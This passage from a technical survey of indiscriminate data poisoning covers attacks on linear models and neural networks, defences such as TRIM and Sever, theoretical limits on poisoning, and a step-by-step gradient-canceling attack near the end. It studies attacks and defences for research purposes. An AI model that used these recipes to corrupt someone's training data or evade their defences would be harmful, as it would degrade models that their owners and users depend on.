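(Regularisation adds one more term, and for logistic regression a given target needs a minimum amount of poison.) On the Enron spam dataset, this attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds. An attack that followed the gradient of the test loss, as Biggio and colleagues had done, took 286 minutes.

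With ε at 3% and outlier removal, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron, from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and from 1% to 8% on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish images. These figures are for whichever of the five defences worked best. On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, the error hardly changed. The attackers in these experiments knew the clean training data and the test set, so a real attacker would probably do less damage.

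Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation can help the attacker. It makes the model less able to fit a small group of poisoned points without changing its predictions elsewhere, even though it limits the influence of any single point.

Defences for regression have a similar weakness. A method called TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors. In the one-point example it would discard the poisoned point and recover a slope of 1. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed poison for which this does not work. Their attacker maximises a weighted combination of damage and stealth:

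$$\alpha \times \text{(validation error)} - (1-\alpha) \times \text{(detection risk)}$$

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the α's of the SVM. The risk term favours points that lie about one standard deviation of the ordinary errors from the clean regression line, where honest points are also common. In one of their synthetic examples, TRIM discarded several honest points but none of the poisoned ones.

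They tested the attack on four real datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices, against TRIM and two other defences. When the attack gave most of the weight to stealth (α = 0.1), most defences left the model less accurate than no defence, even though the attacker did not know which defence was in use. The stealthier poison did less damage to an undefended model, however. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence that takes the model's uncertainty into account, and report that it improves on the earlier ones when there are many stealthy points.

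### Why some datasets resist

The MNIST result of Koh and colleagues could mean that outlier removal works well on digits, or that digits are hard to poison even without it. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four of the best attacks at ε = 3% without defences. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but the damage varied enormously between datasets.

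Suya and colleagues explain the differences with three quantities, all measured along the clean model's weights w:

- Separation is the distance between the average scores w·x of the two classes.
- Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes.
- Size is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that any permitted poisoned point can have.

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Increase (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
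|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census data) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, boundary points removed | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

These results are for SVMs, and logistic regression gave similar ones. On the datasets with large ratios, accuracy fell by about the poisoning ratio or less, while on the two Enron versions it fell by about ten times the poisoning ratio. Clean error is a poor guide to how easily a dataset can be poisoned. The second Enron version, which omits the 3% of points nearest the boundary, has almost no clean error but is the easiest dataset in the table to poison.

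A one-dimensional example shows why separation and spread matter. Suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the averages are 4σ apart. The best boundary is halfway between them and gives an error of 2.3%. If poison moves the boundary by σ, the error rises to 8.0%, because the boundary cuts further into one class. With averages 6σ apart, the same shift only raises the error from 0.1% to 1.1%.

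Suya and colleagues worked out the optimal attack for such bell curves exactly, in a model whose only weight is +1 or −1. If poisoned inputs must lie between −u and u, the attacker needs only the points −u and u, with the wrong labels. If the budget or u is large enough, the poison reverses the sign of the weight and the classifier gets most inputs wrong. Otherwise, the poison can only shift the boundary.

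For linear models in general they prove an upper limit on the damage. With the hinge loss, and leaving regularisation aside, it is

$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; L(w_c;\, \text{clean data}) + \varepsilon\,\big(1 + \text{size}\big)$$

where w_c are the clean model's weights. The proof is short. Every misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned model's error is at most its average loss on clean data. Adding its loss on the poison can only make the total larger. Training chose this model because it has the lowest total loss, so the clean model's total is at least as high. And no permitted point can cost the clean model more than about 1 + size.

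The limit is far too loose to certify any of these datasets. If the weights are scaled so that the class averages are 2 units apart, the ratios in the table give a size of about 9 for the 1s and 7s and about 200 for Enron. At ε = 3%, the second term is then roughly 0.29 for the digits and 6 for Enron. That would allow an error of 29% on the digits, where the best attack left it at 3.6%, and any error at all on Enron. The theorem ranks the datasets correctly, but it does not rule out a much better attack on the digits.

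Four attacks that use different approximations gave similar results, which is better evidence that the digits are resistant. The problem these attacks solve is also much easier than the one for neural networks. Koh and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no attack with a small budget can do much damage to the 1s and 7s when the defender uses both class-centre detectors.

Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation between the three quantities and the damage, although they suspect a causal link. They tested only seven datasets, of which three are pairs of MNIST digits and two are versions of Enron. The ratios in the table use only test points that the clean model classifies correctly. When computed on all test points, the ratios do not explain why Adult loses so little accuracy.

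The results of removing outliers from Enron fit the explanation better. The ratio of separation to size rose from 0.01 to 0.11, and the error after poisoning fell from 34.8% to 28.8%. Separation may also depend on how the data is represented, so a linear layer on a network's learned features can be harder or easier to poison than one on raw pixels.

### The worst case for any learner

All these attacks target particular training methods, and a better method might resist them. But Kearns and Li proved that if the poisoned share is λ, no learner can guarantee an error below λ/(1−λ) on every distribution. This bound equals the poisoning ratio ε, and is about 3.1% at λ = 3%.

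Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a proof that needs only two inputs, u and v. The learner knows the label of u, but the label of v could be 0 or 1. If the training set has 1,000 examples and the poisoned fraction λ is 3%, then 970 examples are clean, and v is just common enough to account for 30 of them. The attacker adds 30 more copies of v with the wrong label.

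The learner now sees v thirty times with each label. If the true label of v were the opposite one, the attacker could produce the same mixture. More data and computing power don't help, since both labels keep appearing equally often. Whichever label the learner chooses, it is wrong in one of the two cases, with an error of 30/970, or 3.1%, on clean data. In general, the tie occurs when the probability p of v satisfies (1−λ)p = λ, so p = λ/(1−λ).

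*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) attributes a weaker version to Kearns and Li, which gives a minimum error of 1.5% at λ = 3%. The two versions are compatible because a proof of the higher minimum also proves the lower one. A learner that labeled v by coin toss would average 1.5% error, but it could not guarantee that error on any single run.

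A learner that chooses the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training set matches the 3.1% limit if it has unlimited data and some classifier in its class is perfect on clean data. The perfect classifier makes mistakes only on the poison, so its mistakes make up at most λ of the training set. The chosen classifier makes no more mistakes than that, so its mistakes on clean examples also make up at most λ of the training set. Since clean examples are 1−λ of the training set, its error on clean data is at most λ/(1−λ).

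This helps to explain how Enron could lose 32 points at a 3% budget. An SVM adds up hinge losses instead of counting mistakes, so a poisoned point far from the boundary can outweigh many clean ones, like the point at x = 10 in the regression. Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes can be computationally hard, even for some very simple classes of rules. The guarantee also would not hold on Enron, which has 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. With so few examples, a linear model might fit both the clean data and the poison perfectly and still do badly on new emails.

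The bound depends on the attacker being able to choose inputs. If the labels of a random 3% of examples are wrong, about 97% of the copies of v still have the right label, and a learner with enough data can find that label. Diochnos shows that learners can cope with random label errors at any rate below 50%, given enough examples. The same is true if an adversary can choose which labels to flip, but only among randomly selected examples.

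The bound proves that some distribution is this bad, but not that natural datasets such as MNIST are. In the proof, the other examples give no information about the label of v, whereas most images of a 6 resemble many other 6s. The best attack in Suya and colleagues' experiments left the SVM for 6s and 9s with 3.0% error, slightly below the 3.1% that no learner can guarantee to beat in the worst case. The bound would matter more for a dataset with a small group of unusual inputs whose labels nothing else in the data helps to predict. It is also not an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do to a particular learner, as the Enron results show.

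Kearns and Li's model, called malicious noise, is essentially additive, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out. In the stronger nasty-noise model, the attacker sees the whole training set and can also remove clean examples of their choice. Suppose v accounts for 60 of 1,000 clean examples. If the attacker replaces 30 of them with wrongly labelled copies, the learner again sees 30 examples of v with each label, but v now has a probability of 6%. The power to remove points therefore doubles the unavoidable error, from about 3% to 6%.

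## Poisoning neural networks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets

Attacks that use different approximations usually do about the same damage to a linear model, which suggests that none is far from the best possible attack. In 2022, Lu and colleagues compared attacks on neural networks and found that the damage differed from attack to attack. Most existing attacks worked only on convex models, and researchers had often tested them on a small part of a dataset, such as two MNIST digits or 1,000 training images. Lu and colleagues ran the attacks they could adapt to neural networks, along with a new attack they had developed, on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets.

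### Following the poison through training

The poison P affects the loss on the validation set V only through the trained weights ŵ, so the chain rule has two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L(\hat{w};V)}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L(\hat{w};V)}{\partial \hat{w}}\;\frac{\partial \hat{w}}{\partial P}$$

One backward pass gives the first factor. The second factor, the response of the trained weights to the poison, is harder to compute. Biggio and colleagues computed it for a support vector machine by solving a small linear system. Similar formulas work for other convex models, but Lu and colleagues cite evidence that these formulas are inaccurate for neural networks.

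*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) presents an attack that differentiates through gradient descent. This is possible because each update depends on the poison and the previous weights. It normally requires storing the weights at every step, which takes too much memory for a large model. The back-gradient attack instead starts from the final weights and runs the updates backwards, recovering the earlier weights as it goes. It also saves time by differentiating through an incomplete training run.

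A one-weight example shows what a short run leaves out. Suppose the training loss has curvature h along some weight, and a small change in the poison p changes the slope of the loss at a rate c. After k gradient steps of size β from a fixed starting point, the weight's response to the poison is

$$\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial p} = -\frac{c}{h}\Big[1-(1-\beta h)^k\Big]$$

The bracket approaches 1 as training continues. After five steps with β = 0.1, it is 0.97 for a steep direction with h = 5 but 0.05 for a flat direction with h = 0.1. If c is the same for both, full training would move the weight 50 times as far in the flat direction as in the steep one, but after five steps the attacker would estimate a ratio of about 2.5. The shortcut therefore underestimates the response most in the directions where poison can move the weights furthest.

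### The total-gradient attack

Lu and colleagues returned to the exact formula for the poisoning gradient, which corresponds to unrolling infinitely many steps. They call their method total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) because the attacker ascends this total gradient while the network descends its ordinary gradient.

The formula contains the inverse of the Hessian H, which is far too large to compute for most networks. But the attacker never needs the whole matrix, only the single vector v that solves

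$$H v = \nabla_w L(\hat{w};V)$$

An algorithm called the conjugate gradient method finds v by improving a guess step by step. Each step needs only the product of H with some vector u, which is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the weights move along u:

$$H u = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\nabla_w L(w+ru;\,D\cup P)-\nabla_w L(w;\,D\cup P)}{r}$$

Standard software computes this product without building H, in time proportional to the number of weights. The result is still an approximation for a neural network, because the formula assumes that the weights are at a minimum, whereas the attack trains the network for only 20 steps after each change in the poison.

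The other new part is a generator, a small second network that takes a clean image and its label and outputs a poisoned image. Earlier attacks mostly optimised poisoned images one at a time. This attack optimises the generator's weights instead, and the generator can then produce any number of poisoned images, so the running time does not grow with ε. The attack is clean-label because it leaves the labels unchanged, but the method does not limit how much the pixels may change.

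The full procedure has three stages:

1. Train the target network on clean data and record its test accuracy. Train the generator to reproduce the images it receives.
2. Hold back 30% of the clean training data as the validation set. Then alternate for 200 passes through the data, updating the generator once to raise the validation loss and the network 20 times to lower its training loss.
3. Generate the poison, train a new network from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together with the same settings as in stage 1, and measure its test accuracy.

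The updates to the network in stage 2 are essential. When Lu and colleagues left them out and kept the weights fixed, the poison lowered a fully connected network's accuracy by only 0.02 points. Training the generator to copy images first also mattered. Without that step, the poison lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 0.41 points instead of 1.11.

### Accuracy drops at a 3% poisoning ratio

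The table gives the accuracy drops on MNIST at ε = 3%, in percentage points. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Hours for the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 63 |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 246 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
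| Total gradient | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 |

The min-max attack searches for points that raise the training loss. Koh and colleagues' improved version also keeps the loss on the poison low at a set of target parameters. Both rely on convexity, which may be why they do so badly on the two networks.

The four optimised attacks had very similar effects on logistic regression. But on the convolutional network, the total-gradient attack lowered accuracy about twelve times as much as the back-gradient attack, and took three days instead of three months. An attacker with only the older methods would have concluded that poisoning barely affects such a network.

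It is not clear how much of the gain comes from the better gradient. Lu and colleagues also ran pGAN, a 2019 attack that likewise uses a neural network to generate poison, and it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.74 points. That is much closer to 1.11 than to 0.09, so generating the poison with a network may account for much of the improvement.

Poisoning raised the convolutional network's error rate by only 1.11 points, but that more than doubled it, from 0.87% to 1.98%. The error rate of logistic regression rose by about a third, from 7.65% to 10.44%. The convolutional network is therefore the most resistant of the three models when the increase in error is measured in points, but the least resistant when it is measured relative to the original error rate.

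The attack did more damage on CIFAR-10. It reduced the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 69.44% to 65.15%, a drop of 4.29 points. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a deeper network with shortcut connections between its layers, fell from 94.95% to 89.41%, a drop of 5.54 points. Both drops were larger than the poisoning ratio. Label flipping reduced the small network's accuracy by 0.45 points and ResNet-18's by only 0.16.

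Lu and colleagues left out the back-gradient attack here because it would have taken too long. They instead used MetaPoison, a targeted attack that they adapted to lower overall accuracy. It unrolls two training steps on each of 24 networks and averages the results. MetaPoison lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.05 percentage points. The reported drop for the small network is 1.13 points, but the drop calculated from the accuracies in the same table is 1.30.

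Even the total-gradient attack took 162 hours on eight processors for ResNet-18. To make it feasible, the researchers split the dataset into eight parts and attacked each separately, which probably made the poison harder to coordinate.

More complex networks did not consistently resist poisoning better. On MNIST, the convolutional network lost fewer points than the simpler fully connected one, but on CIFAR-10 the deeper network lost more.

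### Training-set size, order of moves and the attacker's objective

Larger training sets seem harder to poison, even when the poisoning ratio ε stays the same. Lu and colleagues tested this with the back-gradient attack and the earlier attack on support vector machines, using MNIST 1s and 7s with ε fixed at 3%. Both attacks did less damage as the training set grew. They did not repeat this test with the total-gradient attack.

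Training set size helps to reconcile the older results with the newer ones. Biggio and colleagues got their large increases in error with 100 training images. Muñoz-González and colleagues reported that a small fraction of poison could drastically reduce a model's performance, but their MNIST experiments used 1,000 training images. Poison may do more damage in small training sets because many different settings of the weights fit a few clean images about equally well, so a little poison can decide between them. Another possible reason is that both attacks build their points one by one and may coordinate a large number of them badly, in which case the weaker effect on larger training sets would partly reflect the attacks' limitations.

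The poisoner did better by moving first, whereas a test-time attacker benefits from moving last. When Lu and colleagues reran the attack with the defender leading the Stackelberg game and the attacker following, the accuracy drop fell from 1.11 to 0.47 points for the convolutional network and from 1.50 to 1.06 for the fully connected network. This is probably because a poisoner who leads can plan for how training will respond, while one who follows is working against weights that retraining will replace.

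The attacker's objective matters even more. In a zero-sum game, the attacker tries to raise the same training loss on the combined clean and poisoned data that the defender tries to lower. This is easier to optimise because the poison appears directly in the loss. But the attack barely affected logistic regression or the fully connected network, and the convolutional network's accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%.

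An attacker can raise the training loss just by making poisoned images that are hard to fit, but the network may still classify clean images well. Training on the hard images may even help it learn, and in this case it roughly halved the network's errors.

Using more computation for the attack had mixed results. Taking 20 generator steps for each network step, instead of one generator step for every 20 network steps, increased the accuracy drop for the fully connected network from 1.50 to 1.71 points but required ten times as much computation. Taking 20 steps of each reduced the drop to 1.19 points. Adding more poison helped only modestly, and at very large values of ε, the accuracy drop was far smaller than ε.

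### Transfer between models and resistance to defences

These experiments assume that the attacker knows the network's design and how the victim will train it. To relax this assumption, Lu and colleagues crafted poison on one model and used it in training another, again on MNIST at ε = 3%. Each row of the table gives the accuracy drops caused by poison crafted on one model.

| Poison crafted on | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
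|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison from the simpler models lost much of its effect when the victim used a different model. Poison from the convolutional network worked on all three, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's design could do well by choosing a convolutional surrogate. However, the experiment covers only small models that share a dataset, and it gives little evidence about attackers who also have to guess at the training data.

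Removing suspicious training images left most of the damage in place. Discarding the 3% of images with the highest loss reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop only from 1.11 to 1.10 points. Sever, which removes images whose gradients stand out in a shared direction, reduced it to 0.98. For logistic regression, Sever reduced the drop from 2.79 to 2.13. Lu and colleagues nonetheless call Sever potentially a good defence.

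Lu and colleagues also tried MaxUp, which makes several randomly altered copies of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. They say it is a good defence against test-time adversarial examples, but it made no difference to the poisoning of either network.

### Why wrong labels do so little damage

Giving images the wrong label was the weakest attack on CIFAR-10 and almost harmless to the MNIST networks. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones (ε = 100%), the convolutional MNIST network lost 0.07 points of accuracy and the fully connected one lost 0.1.

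Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, had already reported a more extreme case. Networks trained on MNIST still reached over 90% test accuracy with 100 randomly labelled examples added for every clean one. They found similar tolerance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and when the errors favoured easily confused classes.

A network that learns the most common label for similar images can be right even when most of the labels are random. Among 101 similar images of a 3, suppose one has a clean label and the other 100 have labels drawn uniformly at random from the ten digits. On average, the label 3 appears 11 times and each of the other digits appears 10 times. The correct label's lead is so small that chance can easily put a wrong label ahead in a small sample. Consistent with this, Rolnick and colleagues found that training needs a larger dataset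 as the noise increases.

They also found that label noise acts like a smaller batch size. Images with random labels push the weights in different directions, so their effects tend to cancel within a batch, leaving mainly the contribution of the clean images. Crafted poison does more harm because its images can all push in a similar direction. In the same way, a chosen perturbation does more harm than random noise at test time.

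This tolerance depends on the errors being random, as does Angluin and Laird's 1988 result that two-class learners can cope with any error rate below 50%. An attacker who chooses which images to mislabel, and how, can create ties between labels, as in Kearns and Li's worst case.

Label flipping on MNIST lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 1.52 points, far more than it lowered the networks'. A plausible explanation is that a network has enough weights to fit a few odd images without changing its other predictions much, whereas in a linear model, as in the strongly regularised models that Koh and colleagues attacked, fitting those images better makes the fit to the others worse.

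Zhao and Lao, in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, also found relabelling ineffective in a different set-up, where the victim starts from a pre-trained network and the attacker wants it to assign all new images to one chosen class. Adding images relabelled as that class neither achieved this nor effectively lowered overall accuracy. The attack was stronger when they also altered the images, strengthening the features of the true class and weakening those of the chosen class before applying the wrong label.

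Some theory on label corruption in networks exists for much simpler cases. *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar, 2020) proved that a special training algorithm can approximately recover the weights of certain two-layer regression networks when an adversary shifts the labels by a bounded amount.

### Whether computation is the obstacle

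Lu writes that researchers in about 2022 widely regarded indiscriminate poisoning as essentially harmless to deep networks, but argues that this conclusion may be premature. The 2022 experiments support that caution because there are several signs that their attacks were not close to optimal.

The transfer results show most clearly that the attack missed stronger poison, even on logistic regression, a convex model where the optimisation should be easiest. Poison crafted on the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, compared with 2.79 for poison crafted on logistic regression itself. Lu and colleagues also suspect that their generator was not expressive enough to produce very strong poison against the networks. A measured drop can also depend heavily on the attack, since the total-gradient and back-gradient attacks differed twelvefold on the same network.

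These results don't show that a devastating attack exists. Transfer and extra generator steps improved the attacks by only fractions of a point. Each measured drop in accuracy is a lower bound on the largest drop possible, so the results are consistent with a worst case of 2 points or of 50.

The difficulty of differentiating through training also can't be the whole explanation, because targeted poisoning involves the same kind of bilevel problem and often succeeds. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a ResNet-18 misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes as each of the nine other classes. With slight changes to 1% of the training images, the attacks succeeded in 78.94% of trials on average. About 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial, while about 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

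Their attack avoids the full problem by choosing poison whose training gradient points in roughly the direction that would change the target image's label. A rough approximation can be enough to push one image across a decision boundary. But an indiscriminate attacker needs a weight change that causes errors on thousands of unrelated images, while the clean data pulls the weights the other way. The attacker's goal seems to matter at least as much as the computation.

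*Witches' Brew* (2020) called differentiating through a deep network's whole training run intractable, but *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to use such gradients. It also describes another computational obstacle: ordinary training responds erratically to small changes in the data, so the gradients may mislead an attacker.

To test whether training responds smoothly to changes in the data, the researchers trained a ResNet-9 on the original CIFAR-10 images, then with a random perturbation of 1,000 of them, and then with twice that perturbation. If the response were smooth, the second increase would move each weight in the same direction as the first. Standard training settings did poorly on this test. Wider layers and a different placement of batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, made the response smoother but slightly reduced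 accuracy. With these changes, gradient ascent on the training images raised the validation loss more effectively.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* presents its poisoning attack as the first that effectively degrades accuracy. But the attacker replaces clean images rather than adding to them, and the victim's training settings have been made smoother, so the result is not directly comparable with that of the total-gradient attack. The result does suggest that erratic training hinders attackers who follow gradients, but this is weaker protection than if no damaging poison existed.

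Other researchers are still working on the optimisation itself. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) adapts Lu and colleagues' published code to test a different way of approximating the gradient on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) seeks exact solutions, but for logistic regression with fixed poison labels, and it measures damage by the loss on the clean training data. Finding provably optimal attacks is still a research problem even for one of the simplest classifiers.

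An attacker can also avoid most of the bilevel problem by choosing a bad set of weights first, as Koh and colleagues did for linear models. Lu reports that gradient canceling, an attack of this type, causes larger accuracy drops on neural networks.

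## How much poison a chosen set of parameters requires

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) introduced the gradient canceling attack and a theory of how much poison an attacker needs to make training stop at chosen parameters. For two-class logistic regression, the theory gives the exact amount needed, which better optimisation cannot reduce.

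### Balancing the gradients

As in Koh and colleagues' attack on linear models, the clean and poisoned gradients must cancel at the target parameters. Write g_D(w) for the average gradient over the clean data at weights w, and g_P(w) for the average over the poison. With a poisoned share of λ, training can rest at w only if

$$(1-\lambda)\,g_D(w) + \lambda\, g_P(w) = 0, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad g_D(w) + \varepsilon\, g_P(w) = 0$$

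Because w is fixed, g_D(w) is a fixed list of numbers, one per weight. The poison's average gradient must point in the opposite direction and be 1/ε times as long, which is 33 times as long at ε = 3%. Lu and colleagues use this condition to work out which weights an attacker can reach.

The amount of poison required depends on how large a gradient one training point can produce. Least-squares regression sets no limit, because the gradient of the squared error is the error times the input, and the attacker can make both as large as they like. A single bad point could therefore drag the slope of the one-weight regression to any value. When Lu and colleagues attacked a least-squares model on synthetic data, they reached the target parameters at every ε they tried, but the poisoned points lay farther from the clean ones as ε got smaller.

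### The threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression does have a limit, in one particular direction. Let s = y(w·x) be the model's score for a point, with the sign arranged so that s is positive when the model gives the label y. The loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), and its gradient is

$$\nabla_w \ell = -\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{s}}$$

Now take only the part of this gradient that lies along the weight vector, by multiplying by w:

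$$w\cdot\nabla_w \ell = -\frac{s}{1+e^{s}}$$

This number is the rate at which the loss changes as all the weights grow in proportion. It is negative for a point the model classifies correctly, because larger weights increase the model's confidence in the correct label, and positive for a point it misclassifies. If the target parameters misclassify the clean data, the clean data therefore pulls the weights towards zero, and the poison has to push them outwards. Only poisoned points whose labels match the target model's predictions can do that.

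The outward push of one poisoned point is s/(1 + e^s), which is its score times the probability that the model gives to the other label. If the score is small, the first factor is small. If the score is large, the model already fits the point almost perfectly and the second factor is tiny. The push is greatest at s ≈ 1.28, where it is about 0.28. Putting this into the balance condition gives

$$w\cdot g_D(w) \;=\; \varepsilon \times \Big(\text{average of } \tfrac{s}{1+e^{s}} \text{ over the poison}\Big) \;\le\; 0.28\,\varepsilon$$

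so the attacker needs

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau(w) = \frac{w\cdot g_D(w)}{0.28}$$

If the clean pull w·g_D(w) is negative, the threshold τ is zero and any amount of poison can work.

Lu and colleagues also prove the converse, that a budget at or above the threshold is enough if the attacker may use any inputs. The poison can then consist of many copies of a single point. Restricting the inputs can only raise the amount of poison required. The hinge loss of a support vector machine gives the same kind of threshold, with a cap of 1 instead of 0.28.

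A test of the formula used a toy problem with 200 points in four tight clusters, which logistic regression classifies perfectly. The target weights misclassified every point. The attack lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% when ε was at or above the threshold, and failed to do so below it.

### Small weights and large inputs

Suppose the target model misclassifies every clean point by a margin m, meaning that every clean score s is −m. Each clean point then contributes m/(1 + e^(−m)) to the pull, which is m times the sigmoid of m, and

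$$\tau = \frac{m\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(m)}{0.28}$$

The threshold falls as m decreases. At m = 1 it is about 2.6, so the attacker needs more than two and a half poisoned points for every clean one. It is about 0.19 at m = 0.1 and about 0.018 at m = 0.01, which is within a 3% poisoning budget.

All of these models make the same predictions, all of which are wrong. Dividing every weight by 100 doesn't change the sign of any score and only makes the model less confident. At m = 0.01, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 50.25%.

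The lower threshold requires larger inputs. A poisoned point still has its greatest effect at a score of 1.28, and if the weights are 100 times smaller, the input has to be 100 times larger to get that score. For example, suppose a model has one weight, every clean point is at x = 1 with label +1, and the target weight is −m. The poisoned points are at x = a with label −1.

| Margin m | Threshold with unlimited inputs | Poison input a needed at that threshold | Threshold if a cannot exceed 1 |
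|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 13 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 128 | 1.01 |

The last column comes from the same balance with the poison held at x = 1, which gives ε = e^m for margins up to 1.28. Under this constraint, shrinking the weights helps very little. However small m is, the attacker needs more poisoned points than clean ones, because both groups have the same input and the model predicts the larger group's label. If poison inputs can be up to R times as large as clean ones, ε must exceed 1/R, so a 3% budget requires poison inputs more than 33 times as large as clean ones.

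Real data is less well protected than this example because real clean points differ from each other and some lie close to the boundary. Poison within the normal range can therefore still do damage.

Lu discusses the scaling problem in an appendix to his thesis, using a model with one input and an intercept. The three training points are x = 1 and x = −1, which are positive, and x = 0, which is negative. The best logistic fit ignores x and gives every input a probability of 2/3 of being positive. Doubling the weights raises that probability to 4/5 and halving them lowers it to 0.59, but all three models predict "positive" for every input.

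The formula gives a threshold of about 0.67 for the doubled weights and zero for both the fitted and the halved weights. Adding two positive points at x = 0 confirms the first figure, since four of the five points are then positive and the fitted probability becomes 4/5.

The figure of zero for the halved weights is more doubtful. The intercept is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, but the poison in the proof would have to set that input to a large number. With real data points the extra input stays at 1, so the attacker would need about 14% additional negative points to lower the probability to 0.59. Limiting the inputs therefore restores part of the barrier even in the thesis's example.

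The scaling effect also appears in the experiments. Lu halved the target parameters for three MNIST models and ran the attack again at ε = 3%. The accuracy drop rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points for logistic regression, from 6.10 to 9.29 for a fully connected network and from 9.55 to 12.03 for a convolutional one. These attacks did not restrict the pixels to their normal range, so it is unclear how much a realistic attacker would gain from the scaling.

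The theorem therefore shows that an attacker with a given budget cannot produce particular weights, but it does not rule out any particular drop in accuracy. Other weights with the same predictions may require far less poison. To prove a limit on the accuracy drop, a researcher would have to rule out every set of weights with a larger drop, and Lu and colleagues accept that this may be computationally infeasible.

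### Overwriting the weights

The attacker still needs a good set of target parameters. Lu and colleagues take theirs from parameter corruption, in which someone with access to the trained model overwrites its weights directly. They use Sun and colleagues' 2020 method, which follows the gradient to find a damaging change to the weights within a given size. Few real attackers could overwrite the weights, but parameter corruption is a useful comparison because poisoning changes the same weights indirectly.

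On MNIST, poisoning moved the convolutional network's weights a long way, but in directions that did little harm. The total-gradient attack at ε = 3% changed the weights by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. Overwriting the weights with a change of only 50% lowered accuracy by 24.78 points, and a change of 100% lowered it by 86.15 points.

Distance between weights is a crude measure, however, and the gradient-based method is not always the most damaging way to change the weights by a given amount. When the weights changed by only 10%, random corruption lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 27.13 points, while the gradient-based method lowered it by 0.44 points.

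### The gradient-canceling attack

Once the target is fixed, the attacker looks for poisoned images that bring the combined gradient as close to zero as possible:

$$\min_{P}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\, g_D(w) + \varepsilon\, g_P(w)\,\big\|^2$$

The attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the clean gradient g_D(w) at the target parameters, once.
2. Copy a random sample of clean training images, as many as the budget allows.
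3. Compute the average gradient of these copies at the target parameters, and from it the size of the combined gradient.
4. Change every pixel of the copies slightly in the direction that shrinks the combined gradient. Leave the labels alone.
5. If the attack has to respect a pixel range, move any value outside it back to the nearest permitted value.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5. Lu and colleagues ran 1,000 passes.

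The weights never change during these steps, so the attacker does not have to work out how training would respond. Each pass takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation.

The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

| Model and dataset | Overwriting the weights | Gradient canceling, ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% | Total gradient, ε = 3% | Tabulated threshold |
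|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 2.79 | 1.15 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 1.50 | 2.48 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 5.54 | 1.29 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 4.42 | 1.08 |

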